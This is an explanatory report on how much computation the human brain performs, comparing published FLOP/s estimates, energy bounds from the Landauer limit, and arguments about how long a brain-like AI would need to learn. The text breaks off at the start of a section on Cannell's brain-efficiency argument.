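# Matching the brain in silicon: how much computing it takes, and how long learning would last

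## The argument and the quantities needed to judge it

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will match human abilities often use the human brain as a yardstick. The brain is the only existing system that can do everything a person can do, so forecasters estimate how much computing goes on in it, compare that with what machines deliver, and read a date off the trend in hardware, as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did. One recurring version of this reasoning puts the date a long way off. The brain, after hundreds of millions of years of evolution, still computes far more than current chips do, and a brain-like machine would need years of learning, much as a child does, even once the chips had caught up. In steps:

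1. The human brain performs more useful computation than current silicon hardware.
2. Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the mental work a person can do, needs about as much computation as the brain performs.
3. A machine that learns the way a brain learns must also go through a long development, comparable to a human childhood and education.
4. So human-level AI will arrive years or decades after the hardware for it does.

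Premises 1 and 2 determine only when adequate hardware will exist. Any delay after that comes entirely from premise 3, the claim about development. Someone who thinks the hardware already exists can therefore still expect a long wait while the machine develops. Even if a machine could skip that stage, we might still have to wait for better chips.

The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that the machine's development takes about as much wall-clock time (time outside the machine) as a child's. A learner that went through twenty years of experience in subjective time (time inside the learner) during a month of wall-clock time would satisfy premise 3, but the conclusion would still be false.

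### Two ideas that began apart

The learning half of the argument goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to program one by hand, working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and a lot of blank paper, so that the program would be short, and he assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. Finding a good child program would take trial and error. Turing compared that search with evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to be faster than evolution.

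Turing was much less worried about hardware. He wanted more storage but thought more speed was probably unnecessary, because the parts of a 1950 machine that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves. So he doubted premise 1 and accepted premise 3.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that the computers of the day were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. He compared computing power to engine power in flight, where a strong enough engine can make even a shingle fly but a weak one makes flying extremely hard. He disagreed with Turing about learning. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, observed that animals must each learn individually, while one machine can copy what another has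 learned. Speech-recognition programs took months or years to train, but each customer's copy came already trained. Moravec therefore accepted the hardware premises and rejected premise 3, at least for every machine after the original.

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, rejected premise 2 in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence with good enough programs, and that a billion times more power guaranteed nothing without better ideas. But he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

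More recent writers accept and reject different premises. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, accept all four steps, including that a machine would need some 20 to 30 years of sequential learning unless someone finds a shortcut. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, doubts premise 1, because computers in 2020 already covered the range he found most plausible, and leaves open how hard the software would be to create. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) rejects premise 2, arguing that the best possible algorithms, on hardware as powerful as a brain, would probably be far more than ten times as efficient as the brain at most tasks.

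Copying resolves less of the disagreement than Moravec's example suggests. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that once one machine has the equivalent of a doctorate, a company can set hundreds of copies to work. The remaining dispute is about how long the first machine takes to reach that level.

### Neurons and FLOP

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Carlsmith cites a count of about 86 billion neurons in an adult human brain. A typical neuron receives signals on branching fibres, the dendrites, and sends them along one long fibre, the axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a nerve impulse or spike, down the axon. At the axon's endings, the impulse reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Neuroscientists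 often summarise the size of this change as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons. The arrival of one impulse at one synapse is a synaptic event, and most published estimates of the brain's computation start by counting these events.

Computer engineers count floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, like miles and miles per hour. Brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so every brain figure in FLOP/s is a translation. The translation is rough because, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, neurons are noisy, and the exact timing of a signal or the chemistry around the cell can matter.

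This report uses scientific notation for large numbers, so 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, or a million billion. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e13 and 1e17 are four orders of magnitude apart. Estimates in this field often differ by that much, so a factor of two hardly counts as disagreement.

Even "current silicon" can refer to machines whose speeds differ by several orders of magnitude. In an exchange of comments with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress followed the computer on the median researcher's desk or the largest machine that any AI researcher could use. By Moravec's figures, the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) rated an expensive workstation of the mid-1990s at 100 million operations per second, which fell short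 of the brain by a factor of a million.

Training and inference require very different amounts of computation. Training adjusts a model until it performs well, and inference runs the finished model. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. On a chip that delivers 1e14 FLOP/s, roughly what Nvidia's V100 offered in 2020, labelling the picture would take a ten-thousandth of a second and training would take about 28 hours, assuming the chip was fully used throughout. Premises 1 and 2 concern the computation needed to run a mind, and premise 3 adds the computation needed to produce one.

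Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. They loosely correspond to synaptic weights in the brain. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) compares the roughly 0.1 trillion parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with a very loose estimate of 100 trillion for the brain. Gwern adds that many neuroscience results imply it would take thousands of model parameters to match each of the brain's. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers measure training data in tokens.

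A machine can match the brain in FLOP/s and still fail to run a brain model if it can't store the model's data or move it to the processors fast enough. Memory is how much data a machine can store, and bandwidth is how fast data moves between memory and processors, or between chips. Carlsmith gives the example of the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights of his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. (Moravec had budgeted 100 terabytes, at one byte per synapse.) According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips, rather than raw processing power.

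### What "matching the brain" can mean

People who give wildly different numbers for the brain are often answering different questions.

The most literal way to match the brain is to reproduce its biology. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that only gets the outputs right a "simulation". Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but, if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, will most likely make one up. The computing power an emulation needs depends on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates, which Carlsmith reports, range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour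 of single molecules. Nobody yet knows which level is enough.

A looser target is the brain's way of learning. Turing's child machine is one example, since it needs no simulated cells, only the capacity to learn from teaching as a child does. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a brain-like theory should match the brain's overall architecture and learn on the fly, and that copying cellular detail is not sufficient. Premise 3 applies most naturally to this sense of matching. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes the long development in which people learn about the world and absorb their culture through reinforcement and imitation. A machine with the same learning algorithm and the same kind of experience might need a similar development, though one with a different algorithm might not.

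The loosest target, and the one Carlsmith mainly uses, is performance by any method. Only the inputs and outputs count. One of his sample tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and write code that solves it within an hour. He compares his method to estimating the bricks needed for a new bridge by looking at an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, but a better design might use far fewer. Likewise, his FLOP/s figures are amounts that would probably suffice, given the right software, but they provide little evidence about the minimum.

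A number's meaning can change when another paper reuses it. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* adopts his figure but describes it as the computation needed for brain-like competence achieved "in a brain-like way", which is a stricter requirement. This use is defensible because Carlsmith also gives about 1e15 as his median for one particular type of brain model, but one claim could be true without the other.

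The main estimates sort as follows.

| Estimate | What it counts | Sense of "matching" |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's range | FLOP/s to run a brain model at a given level of detail | Biology |
| Bounds from the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing one bit must dissipate | The most bit erasures the brain's energy supply could pay for | Biology, as a ceiling |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's brain figure | Computation the brain itself performs | Biology, as a stand-in for performance |
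| Moravec's figure | Efficient programs that do the brain's job, scaled up from the retina | Performance |
| Carlsmith's range | FLOP/s sufficient for the brain's tasks | Performance |
| Lifetime anchor | Computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood | Learning |
| Evolution's computation | The search that produced the human learner | Learning, including the cost of finding the algorithm |
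| Comparisons of human and machine data | Experience needed to reach a given level | Learning |

The table shows a weakness in the four-step argument. Its defenders tend to support premise 1 with counts of biological activity, while premise 2 is about performance and premise 3 is about learning. To connect these premises, they must also claim that whatever performs like a brain must compute and learn like one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls the step from brain-equivalent computing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "assumed rather than demonstrated". Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who regard the brain as the best anchor available, give only an 80% chance that AGI's computing needs will fall within four orders of magnitude of the brain's.

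### The estimates to make, in order

Judging the argument requires a chain of estimates, so an error in one carries into the estimates that depend on it. For example, overstating the brain's FLOP/s a hundredfold also overstates the lifetime anchor a hundredfold.

1. How many FLOP/s does the brain perform, and how many would be enough for its tasks?
2. Does the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, use energy so efficiently that silicon cannot catch up?
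3. What do current machines deliver per chip, per dollar and per watt, once memory and bandwidth have taken their toll?
4. How much training compute, in total FLOP, does a lifetime of learning represent? The simplest answer multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the number of seconds from birth to adulthood.
5. How much of evolution's search must developers repeat before they have a learner worth educating?
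6. How much data does the learner need? This is its sample efficiency, and people and machines may differ widely in it.
7. How long does the learning last on the clock? If training takes $C$ FLOP on a machine that sustains $R$ FLOP/s, and includes $N$ trials that must follow one another and last a time $t$ each, then the wall-clock time $T$ satisfies $T \ge \max(C/R,\ N t)$. More chips raise $R$ and so shrink $C/R$, but they do nothing to $N t$.
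8. In what year does all this come together? The simple answer adds the learning time to the year in which the hardware becomes affordable. Algorithmic progress complicates the sum, because the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls from year to year while the hardware improves.

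## Estimating how much computation the brain performs

Published estimates of the brain's computation range from about 1e12 to about 1e21 FLOP/s. Most of this spread comes from estimates of the arithmetic needed to model one synaptic event, which differ by a factor of ten million. Counts of synapses differ by only about a factor of ten.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, describes four methods of estimating this amount, on which he consulted more than 30 experts. He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, in which he counts what the brain's cells do and works out how much arithmetic would reproduce it. In the functional method, he takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do and scales up to the whole brain. He also considers the brain's energy supply as a possible upper limit, and the rate at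 which its cells exchange messages. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

### Counting synaptic events

The mechanistic method starts from the idea that a process inside a cell matters to a person's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced those signals could therefore ignore most of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith adds up three costs:

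$$\text{total FLOP/s} = \text{standard signalling} + \text{learning} + \text{other signalling}$$

Standard signalling covers the impulses that arrive at synapses and how the receiving neurons respond. Because an impulse travels to all the synapses along a neuron's axon, multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of synaptic events per second. Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which is slower than many earlier estimates assumed.

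| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 |
| Average firing rate, per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 1e13 | 1e15 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| **FLOP/s for synaptic events** | **1e13** | **1e17** |
| Neurons | 1e11 | 1e11 |
| FLOP/s within each neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **FLOP/s within all neurons** | **1e13** | **1e17** |

One FLOP per event is enough for the simplest models, in which each arriving impulse just adds the synapse's weight to a running total. The high figure is 100 times larger, to allow for complications that those models omit.

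The lower rows estimate the compute needed to model whether each neuron fires. A million FLOP/s per neuron is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes the electric currents through the cell's membrane and treats the whole cell as having one voltage. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to think even that much detail unnecessary. The two totals cover the same range, so adding them at most doubles the result, which still rounds to 1e13 to 1e17.

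The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neurons grow and lose synapses as well as changing their weights. Carlsmith found that various models of these changes would plausibly fit within the same range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Many of the changes are also slow, so a program could update them less often than it updates the neurons' firing. Several of the experts he consulted were sympathetic to this view, but not all.

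Other signalling covers everything else, including additional chemical messengers, cells other than neurons, electrical synapses and local electric fields. Carlsmith accepts that some of these may be important to how the brain works, but argues that they wouldn't add much to the computation needed, because each is slower, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly relevant than ordinary impulses. An estimate of up to 1e17 FLOP/s leaves room for many slow processes.

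The range of 1e13 to 1e17 depends mostly on a judgement about which models of a neuron are good enough. Nobody can check that judgement directly yet, because neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron in a behaving animal turns its inputs into outputs.

Carlsmith lists reasons the true figure might fall outside the range. It could be higher if the brain depends on very precise timing, if dendrites do a lot of computing of their own, or if a program has to recalculate every synapse at regular time steps instead of only when an impulse arrives. It could be lower if neurons are so noisy and redundant that modelling them one by one is unnecessary.

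The mechanistic method also overestimates the computation done by machines whose workings we know. If an engineer counted one FLOP for every transistor switch in a processor, the total would be far higher than the number of FLOP the processor performs, because a single FLOP takes a great many switches. Overall, Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure for the brain more convincing.

### Scaling up from the parts that computers can copy

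The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results to the brain along about a million axons. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 1e9 calculations per second, on the assumption that the job is to detect edges and motion. To get from the retina to the brain, one can compare their mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives multipliers from 1e3 to 1e6. Carlsmith therefore gets 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain from Moravec's starting point. (Moravec himself settled on about 1e14.)

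But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate where a moving object is going, signal when something expected fails to appear, and adapt to different levels of light. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks, programs built from many layers of simple artificial neurons, to predict how the retina's output cells will fire. Carlsmith estimates that running such a network for a whole retina would take 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s. He is very unsure of these numbers because they depend on the size of the image and on how the networks would scale to a million cells.

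These two estimates for the same tissue differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Some of that gap comes from computation the retina does that Moravec left out, and some may be waste, since nobody has shown that the networks need to be as large as they are. The retina is also an unusual sample of the brain, because it is more specialised than the rest, changes less with experience and has to fit inside an eye.

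The visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles signals from the eyes, is more typical. Carlsmith compares it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts images into a thousand categories using about 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 1e10 FLOP/s. Extending this figure to the whole brain requires two corrections. The network is worse than a person in some respects, so matching a person would take some multiple of its computation. Classifying images also occupies only a fraction of the visual cortex, which contains roughly 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons.

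In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that human-level classification would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses, or 1e12 FLOP/s, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex. That is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s. More modest assumptions give 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s. More demanding ones, in which the task would take 1,000 times the network's computation and occupies 1% of the primary visual cortex, give 3e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

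Carlsmith trusts the functional method less mainly because these inputs are, in his words, "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and it's unclear what share of its processing any one task uses. The networks make mistakes that people don't, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to fix them. Still, he takes the exercise as weak evidence that 1e17 isn't much too low as an upper figure. To get a figure well above that, he would have to assume that the network does less than a thousandth of the work needed to model a hundredth of the first visual area, which seems extreme.

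Estimates based on communication fall on both sides of 1e15 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the rate at which a computer can follow links through a network. If each synaptic event counts as following one link, the brain performs about 2e13 to 6e14 TEPS. Large supercomputers have around 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, so a machine with the same balance and the brain's TEPS would have 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. This conversion assigns over 500 FLOP to each synaptic event because supercomputers are built in that proportion, but a brain need not be. Carlsmith also reports a loose comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised the foundation Carlsmith worked for. Christiano thought the brain's capacity for communication looked no better than that of a single V100 chip, which would suggest 1e14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith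 did not check either estimate.

For these reasons, Carlsmith thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he gives a probability of under 10% that more than 1e21 is required. Those two judgements are compatible with nearly even odds that the requirement lies in the six orders of magnitude between them, so he doesn't rule out estimates much higher than his own.

### Where the figure of 1e20 to 1e21 comes from

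Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, which is 100,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central figure. They get the higher estimate by multiplying by about 1,000 because they think individual neurons are much more complex than simple models of them, and by about 100 because they think neurons compute much more often. Without these two factors, their estimate would be 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range, so they and Carlsmith don't really disagree about how many neurons or synapses the brain has.

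Dividing their total by 1e14 synaptic events per second gives one to ten million FLOP per event, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. Part of that computation is unrelated to the events, though. Carlsmith counts no FLOP for a synapse that receives no impulse. But if the neuron's internal state keeps changing between impulses in ways that affect its output, a program has to keep recalculating it, and the amount of computation depends on how many times a second it does so.

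The estimate of the brain's computation matters a great deal to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast. They give only a 16% chance that the cost of running an AI able to replace a human worker will fall below $25 an hour in time for transformative AI by 2043.

The best-known evidence that single neurons are complex comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London's *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They fed varied patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of large cell in the cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the simulated cell well. When the researchers removed the cell's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. These receptors let neighbouring synapses strengthen each other's effects,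 so most of the difficulty in predicting the output came from interactions within the dendrites.

Carlsmith notes that this work could imply about 1e21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 1e10 FLOP/s for each of 1e11 neurons, or 10,000 times the most he allows for the processes within a neuron.

The experiment is strong evidence against the picture of a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. It is much weaker evidence about how much computation a neuron contributes to thought. The artificial network's size depends on how hard the cell's behaviour is for that sort of network to learn, and a program written with knowledge of the cell might reproduce the same behaviour in far fewer steps. The network also had to predict output to the millisecond. If real neurons are too noisy to repeat their output that exactly, the rest of the brain can't depend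 on such detail, and an AI doesn't need to reproduce it. Because the network was imitating a simulated neuron, the result also can't show which of the cell's features matter to a living animal.

### Testing the high estimate against existing programs

Christiano criticised the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He doubted that each neuron does an enormous amount of internal calculation for every short message it sends, as such a high figure requires, since people very rarely design computing systems that way. He had seen no plausible suggestion of what all that calculation would be for. He was also unpersuaded by the argument that synapses must compute a lot because they contain so many proteins, since synapses have many other functions. Still, he thought roughly even odds on this question would be reasonable before taking the success of machine learning into account.

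Christiano also argued from that success. If the brain performs 1e20 FLOP/s and driving uses at least 1% of it, then a program running on 1e14 FLOP/s has 10,000 times too little computation to drive as well as a person. He presented this as a consequence of the paper's view, but later conceded that the inference was his own and probably not justified. He also mentioned robot controllers with a few hundred thousand artificial neurons that seemed about as competent as insects. Under the paper's conversion rate between real and artificial neurons, they should have done worse than a nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons.

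The visual cortex allows a similar test with Carlsmith's numbers. If image classification occupies 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain, and the brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, then the brain spends between 1e16 and 1e18 FLOP/s on it. EfficientNet-B2 uses 1e10. People are better at the task, but the high estimate can be right only if matching them would take at least a million times more computation than EfficientNet-B2 uses. Carlsmith allowed at most a factor of a thousand. These shares of the brain are guesses, so the test isn't decisive, but they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude to change the result.

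One of the paper's two authors replied that they had never claimed that a computer must simulate neurons precisely to be as useful as a brain. He said AI was already much better than people at some tasks and would overtake them at others, although the first AGI systems would probably be expensive and uneven. Christiano then asked where the estimate came from, since the paper measured a neuron's complexity by the computation needed to fit a fairly precise model of it.

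I think that is the right question to ask. If precise simulation is unnecessary, the high figure of 1e20 may still describe what goes on in a brain, but it is no longer an estimate of how much computation an AI would need.

### Running the brain's algorithm without its cells

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues for a lower figure than Carlsmith's. He gives a 75% chance that, three years after researchers learn how to build an AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run one at human speed. He assumes the PC has a graphics card that performs 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

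Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count and lowers it. He thinks 1e14 is a much better estimate of the number of synapses than 1e15, and that 0.1 impulses per second is closer to the truth than 1, so he estimates 1e13 to 1e14 synaptic events per second. He also thinks one FLOP per event is plenty. That gives at most 1e14 FLOP/s, even for a program that tracks every event.

He then argues that a sensible program wouldn't track every event. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also simulate the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator until the simulated calculator displays the product, but that would be orders of magnitude slower. Byrnes thinks that simulating neurons is like simulating the calculator, and that a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly, using perhaps a hundredth of the computation.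 He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100, and he leaves it out of his 1e14 estimate as a margin of safety.

In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock ran a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, imperfect imitations had run well on 25-megahertz PCs, sometimes with small fixes for individual games. Another program simulates every transistor in very old games, and as of 2011 the fastest computers couldn't run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed that way. So the computation needed to imitate a machine depends heavily on how much of its inner workings the imitation reproduces.

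The analogy is limited because programmers know what multiplication is and can tell when a game is playing properly, but nobody knows the brain's algorithm well enough to say which details are safe to drop. Byrnes avoids this problem by assuming that researchers have already found the algorithm and had three years to improve it. His figure therefore applies to a mature design, and the first human-level AI could need far more computation. His main worry is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation and will make up for it with brute force.

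In their objections, commenters on the post mostly returned to an estimate of about 1e17 FLOP/s. One of them, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, counted 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and assumed that a program would update every connection 1,000 times a second. That comes to 6.8e16 operations per second. His estimate didn't require an elaborate model of the neuron, only one multiplication and addition per connection at each step. Nearly all the difference from Byrnes's figure comes from updating connections at fixed intervals instead of only when impulses arrive.

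Byrnes replied that a program doesn't need to copy the brain's wiring neuron by neuron. The cortex contains small columns of about 100 closely connected neurons, and a programmer might be able to replace a whole column with one unit that does the same job. He also sketched a simplified dendrite in which synapses sit in clusters of ten. If all ten synapses in a cluster receive impulses at once, the cluster sets off a local electrical spike, and distant clusters don't affect each other. A program could reproduce this without multiplication, by checking whether every synapse in any one cluster is active. Byrnes doesn't claim that real dendrites are this tidy, but his sketch shows that complicated dendrites, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take as a reason for a higher figure, could take little computation to reproduce once someone understands them.

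Another commenter accepted about 1e14 synaptic events per second but objected that graphics chips are badly suited to processing them. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours, while the chips reach their advertised speeds only on dense grids of numbers. Filling in the missing connections with zeros raises 1e14 synapses to 1e15, and updating those 100 times a second takes 1e17 FLOP/s. This figure is for running a brain-like network on a particular kind of chip, and it would shrink with better-suited hardware or a different program. The same commenter thought that moving the data would be an even tighter limit, and would take about 100 of the graphics cards Byrnes had in mind. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, also argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which comes to 1e17 FLOP/s for 1e14 synapses.

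The brain's language areas can also be compared with GPT-3. Byrnes guessed that these areas make up about a tenth of the cortex and that a thought takes around 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 1e14 FLOP/s, one thought in those areas needs about 3e12 FLOP. He estimated that a comparable step in GPT-3, a forward and then a backward pass through the network, needs 3e11 FLOP. The commenter who had raised the problem of dense grids thought 8e11 was closer, and judged the brain and GPT-3 about equal within the uncertainty.

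At 1e20 FLOP/s, the same language areas would use 3e18 FLOP on each thought, about four million times the commenter's figure for GPT-3. GPT-3 was far less capable than a person, and treating one of its steps as a thought is questionable, but a gap that large is still hard to reconcile with how much GPT-3 could do. The image classification comparison gave a similar gap.

### What the estimates support

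Whether brains still out-compute silicon depends more on which of these estimates is right than on any detail of the hardware. There is a reasonably good case that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, and 1e17 is a cautious estimate that allows for regular updating and poorly suited chips. Estimates of 1e20 and above assume that the brain makes use of all the computation needed to imitate its neurons, but comparisons with vision and language programs are evidence against that. The weakness of the low estimates is that they depend on an algorithm nobody has yet written.

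| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, mechanistic | Synaptic events, plus processes within neurons and learning | 1e13–1e17 | Measurements of how neurons in behaving animals turn inputs into outputs |
| Carlsmith, from Moravec's retina figure | Edge and motion detection, scaled up | 1e12–1e15 | A program that does everything the retina does |
| Carlsmith, from networks that model the retina | Predicting the firing of the retina's output cells, scaled up | 1e16–1e20 | Smaller networks that predict equally well |
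| Carlsmith, visual cortex | Image classification, scaled up | 1e13–3e17 | Knowing what share of the cortex the task uses |
| AI Impacts | Links followed per second, converted at supercomputers' ratio | 1e16–3e17 | A better-founded ratio of processing to communication |
| Beniaguev, Segev and London's network, applied to every neuron | Imitating each neuron's output | about 1e21 | A cheaper model of the neuron, or proof that the brain uses the detail |
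| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Conventional count, raised for complex neurons and frequent computing | 1e20–1e21 | Evidence on whether neurons do useful computing between impulses |
| Byrnes | Synaptic events at one FLOP each, as an upper limit | 1e14 | Discovering the brain's algorithm and finding it costly to run |
| Commenters on Byrnes's post | Updating every synapse on a clock | about 1e17 | Programs or chips that skip inactive synapses |

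## Whether the brain's energy efficiency puts it out of silicon's reach

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), the world's largest supercomputer draws over a million times as much power and still falls short of human intelligence. A less efficient machine can still match the brain if its owner pays for more electricity. The efficiency gap therefore matters to timelines only if that electricity is unaffordable, or if physics leaves chips too little room to improve.

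### How much computing 20 watts can pay for

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that erasing a bit of information has a minimum energy cost. Before the erasure the bit could be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is a 0 either way, so the memory has half as many possible states. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least as much disorder as the memory lost, and they gain it by absorbing heat. The least heat per bit is $kT\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the absolute temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. For the brain, that is the blood and the skull, at about 310 kelvin:

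$$kT\ln 2 \approx 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

If the brain spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits at this price, it could erase about 7e21 a second.

Carlsmith uses this number, which he rounds to 1e22, as an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. To do so, he has to assume that one FLOP is enough to reproduce whatever the brain does for each bit it erases. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this bound, though he doesn't consider the method airtight.

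Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, published notes on his conversations with several physicists about this argument. In *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan called the argument a very reasonable loose upper bound. He expected computers in general to erase about one bit per operation, because they rarely do many complicated things to a bit before discarding it. A system that performed many operations per erasure would be close to thermodynamically reversible, meaning it would waste almost no energy as heat. Kaplan doubted that anything as big and warm as a brain works that way.

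Jess Riedel agreed in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), giving the example of a rock flying towards someone's head. Trillions of photons bounce off the rock towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, so it must discard a great deal of information. Riedel said the bound depends on a digital computer being able to simulate the brain's kind of computation without much overhead, and he would be fairly shocked if it couldn't.

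The other two physicists were more cautious about converting the limit on bit erasures into FLOP. Michael Frank works on reversible computing, which aims to avoid erasing bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), he accepted the limit but was reluctant to convert it because so little is known about which processes in the brain matter to thought. Some slow chemical changes might do useful work for less than the usual energy, although he expected them to make little difference to the total. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert accepted the calculation as a rough first pass but said that a rigorous version would be a large research project. Landauer's formula covers a simple device in contact with one source of heat, while the brain is in contact with several and constantly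 takes in new information. Wolpert still thought that anyone who claims the brain needs much more than 1e22 FLOP/s has to answer the argument.

The bound implies that human-level performance doesn't require 1e43 FLOP/s, the top of Sandberg and Bostrom's range, which they give for a model of individual molecules. It is too loose to rule out Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, but it makes the upper end of their range look strange as a measure of what the brain itself computes. At one erasure per FLOP, a brain that performed 1e21 FLOP/s would be within a factor of seven of the Landauer limit, and at ten erasures per FLOP it would exceed the limit.

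None of these physicists expected the brain to be near the limit. Riedel pointed out that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than sending the signal requires. Kaplan compared the bound to capping the number of fraudulent votes in a US election at the population of the world.

### Cannell's case that the brain is already near the limit

Cannell (2022) argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. If so, chips will reach the brain's efficiency only near the end of Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. He also expects that AI in such a world would have to be brain-like and would need to be raised and educated roughly as people are. His argument would therefore support both the hardware premises and the learning premise.

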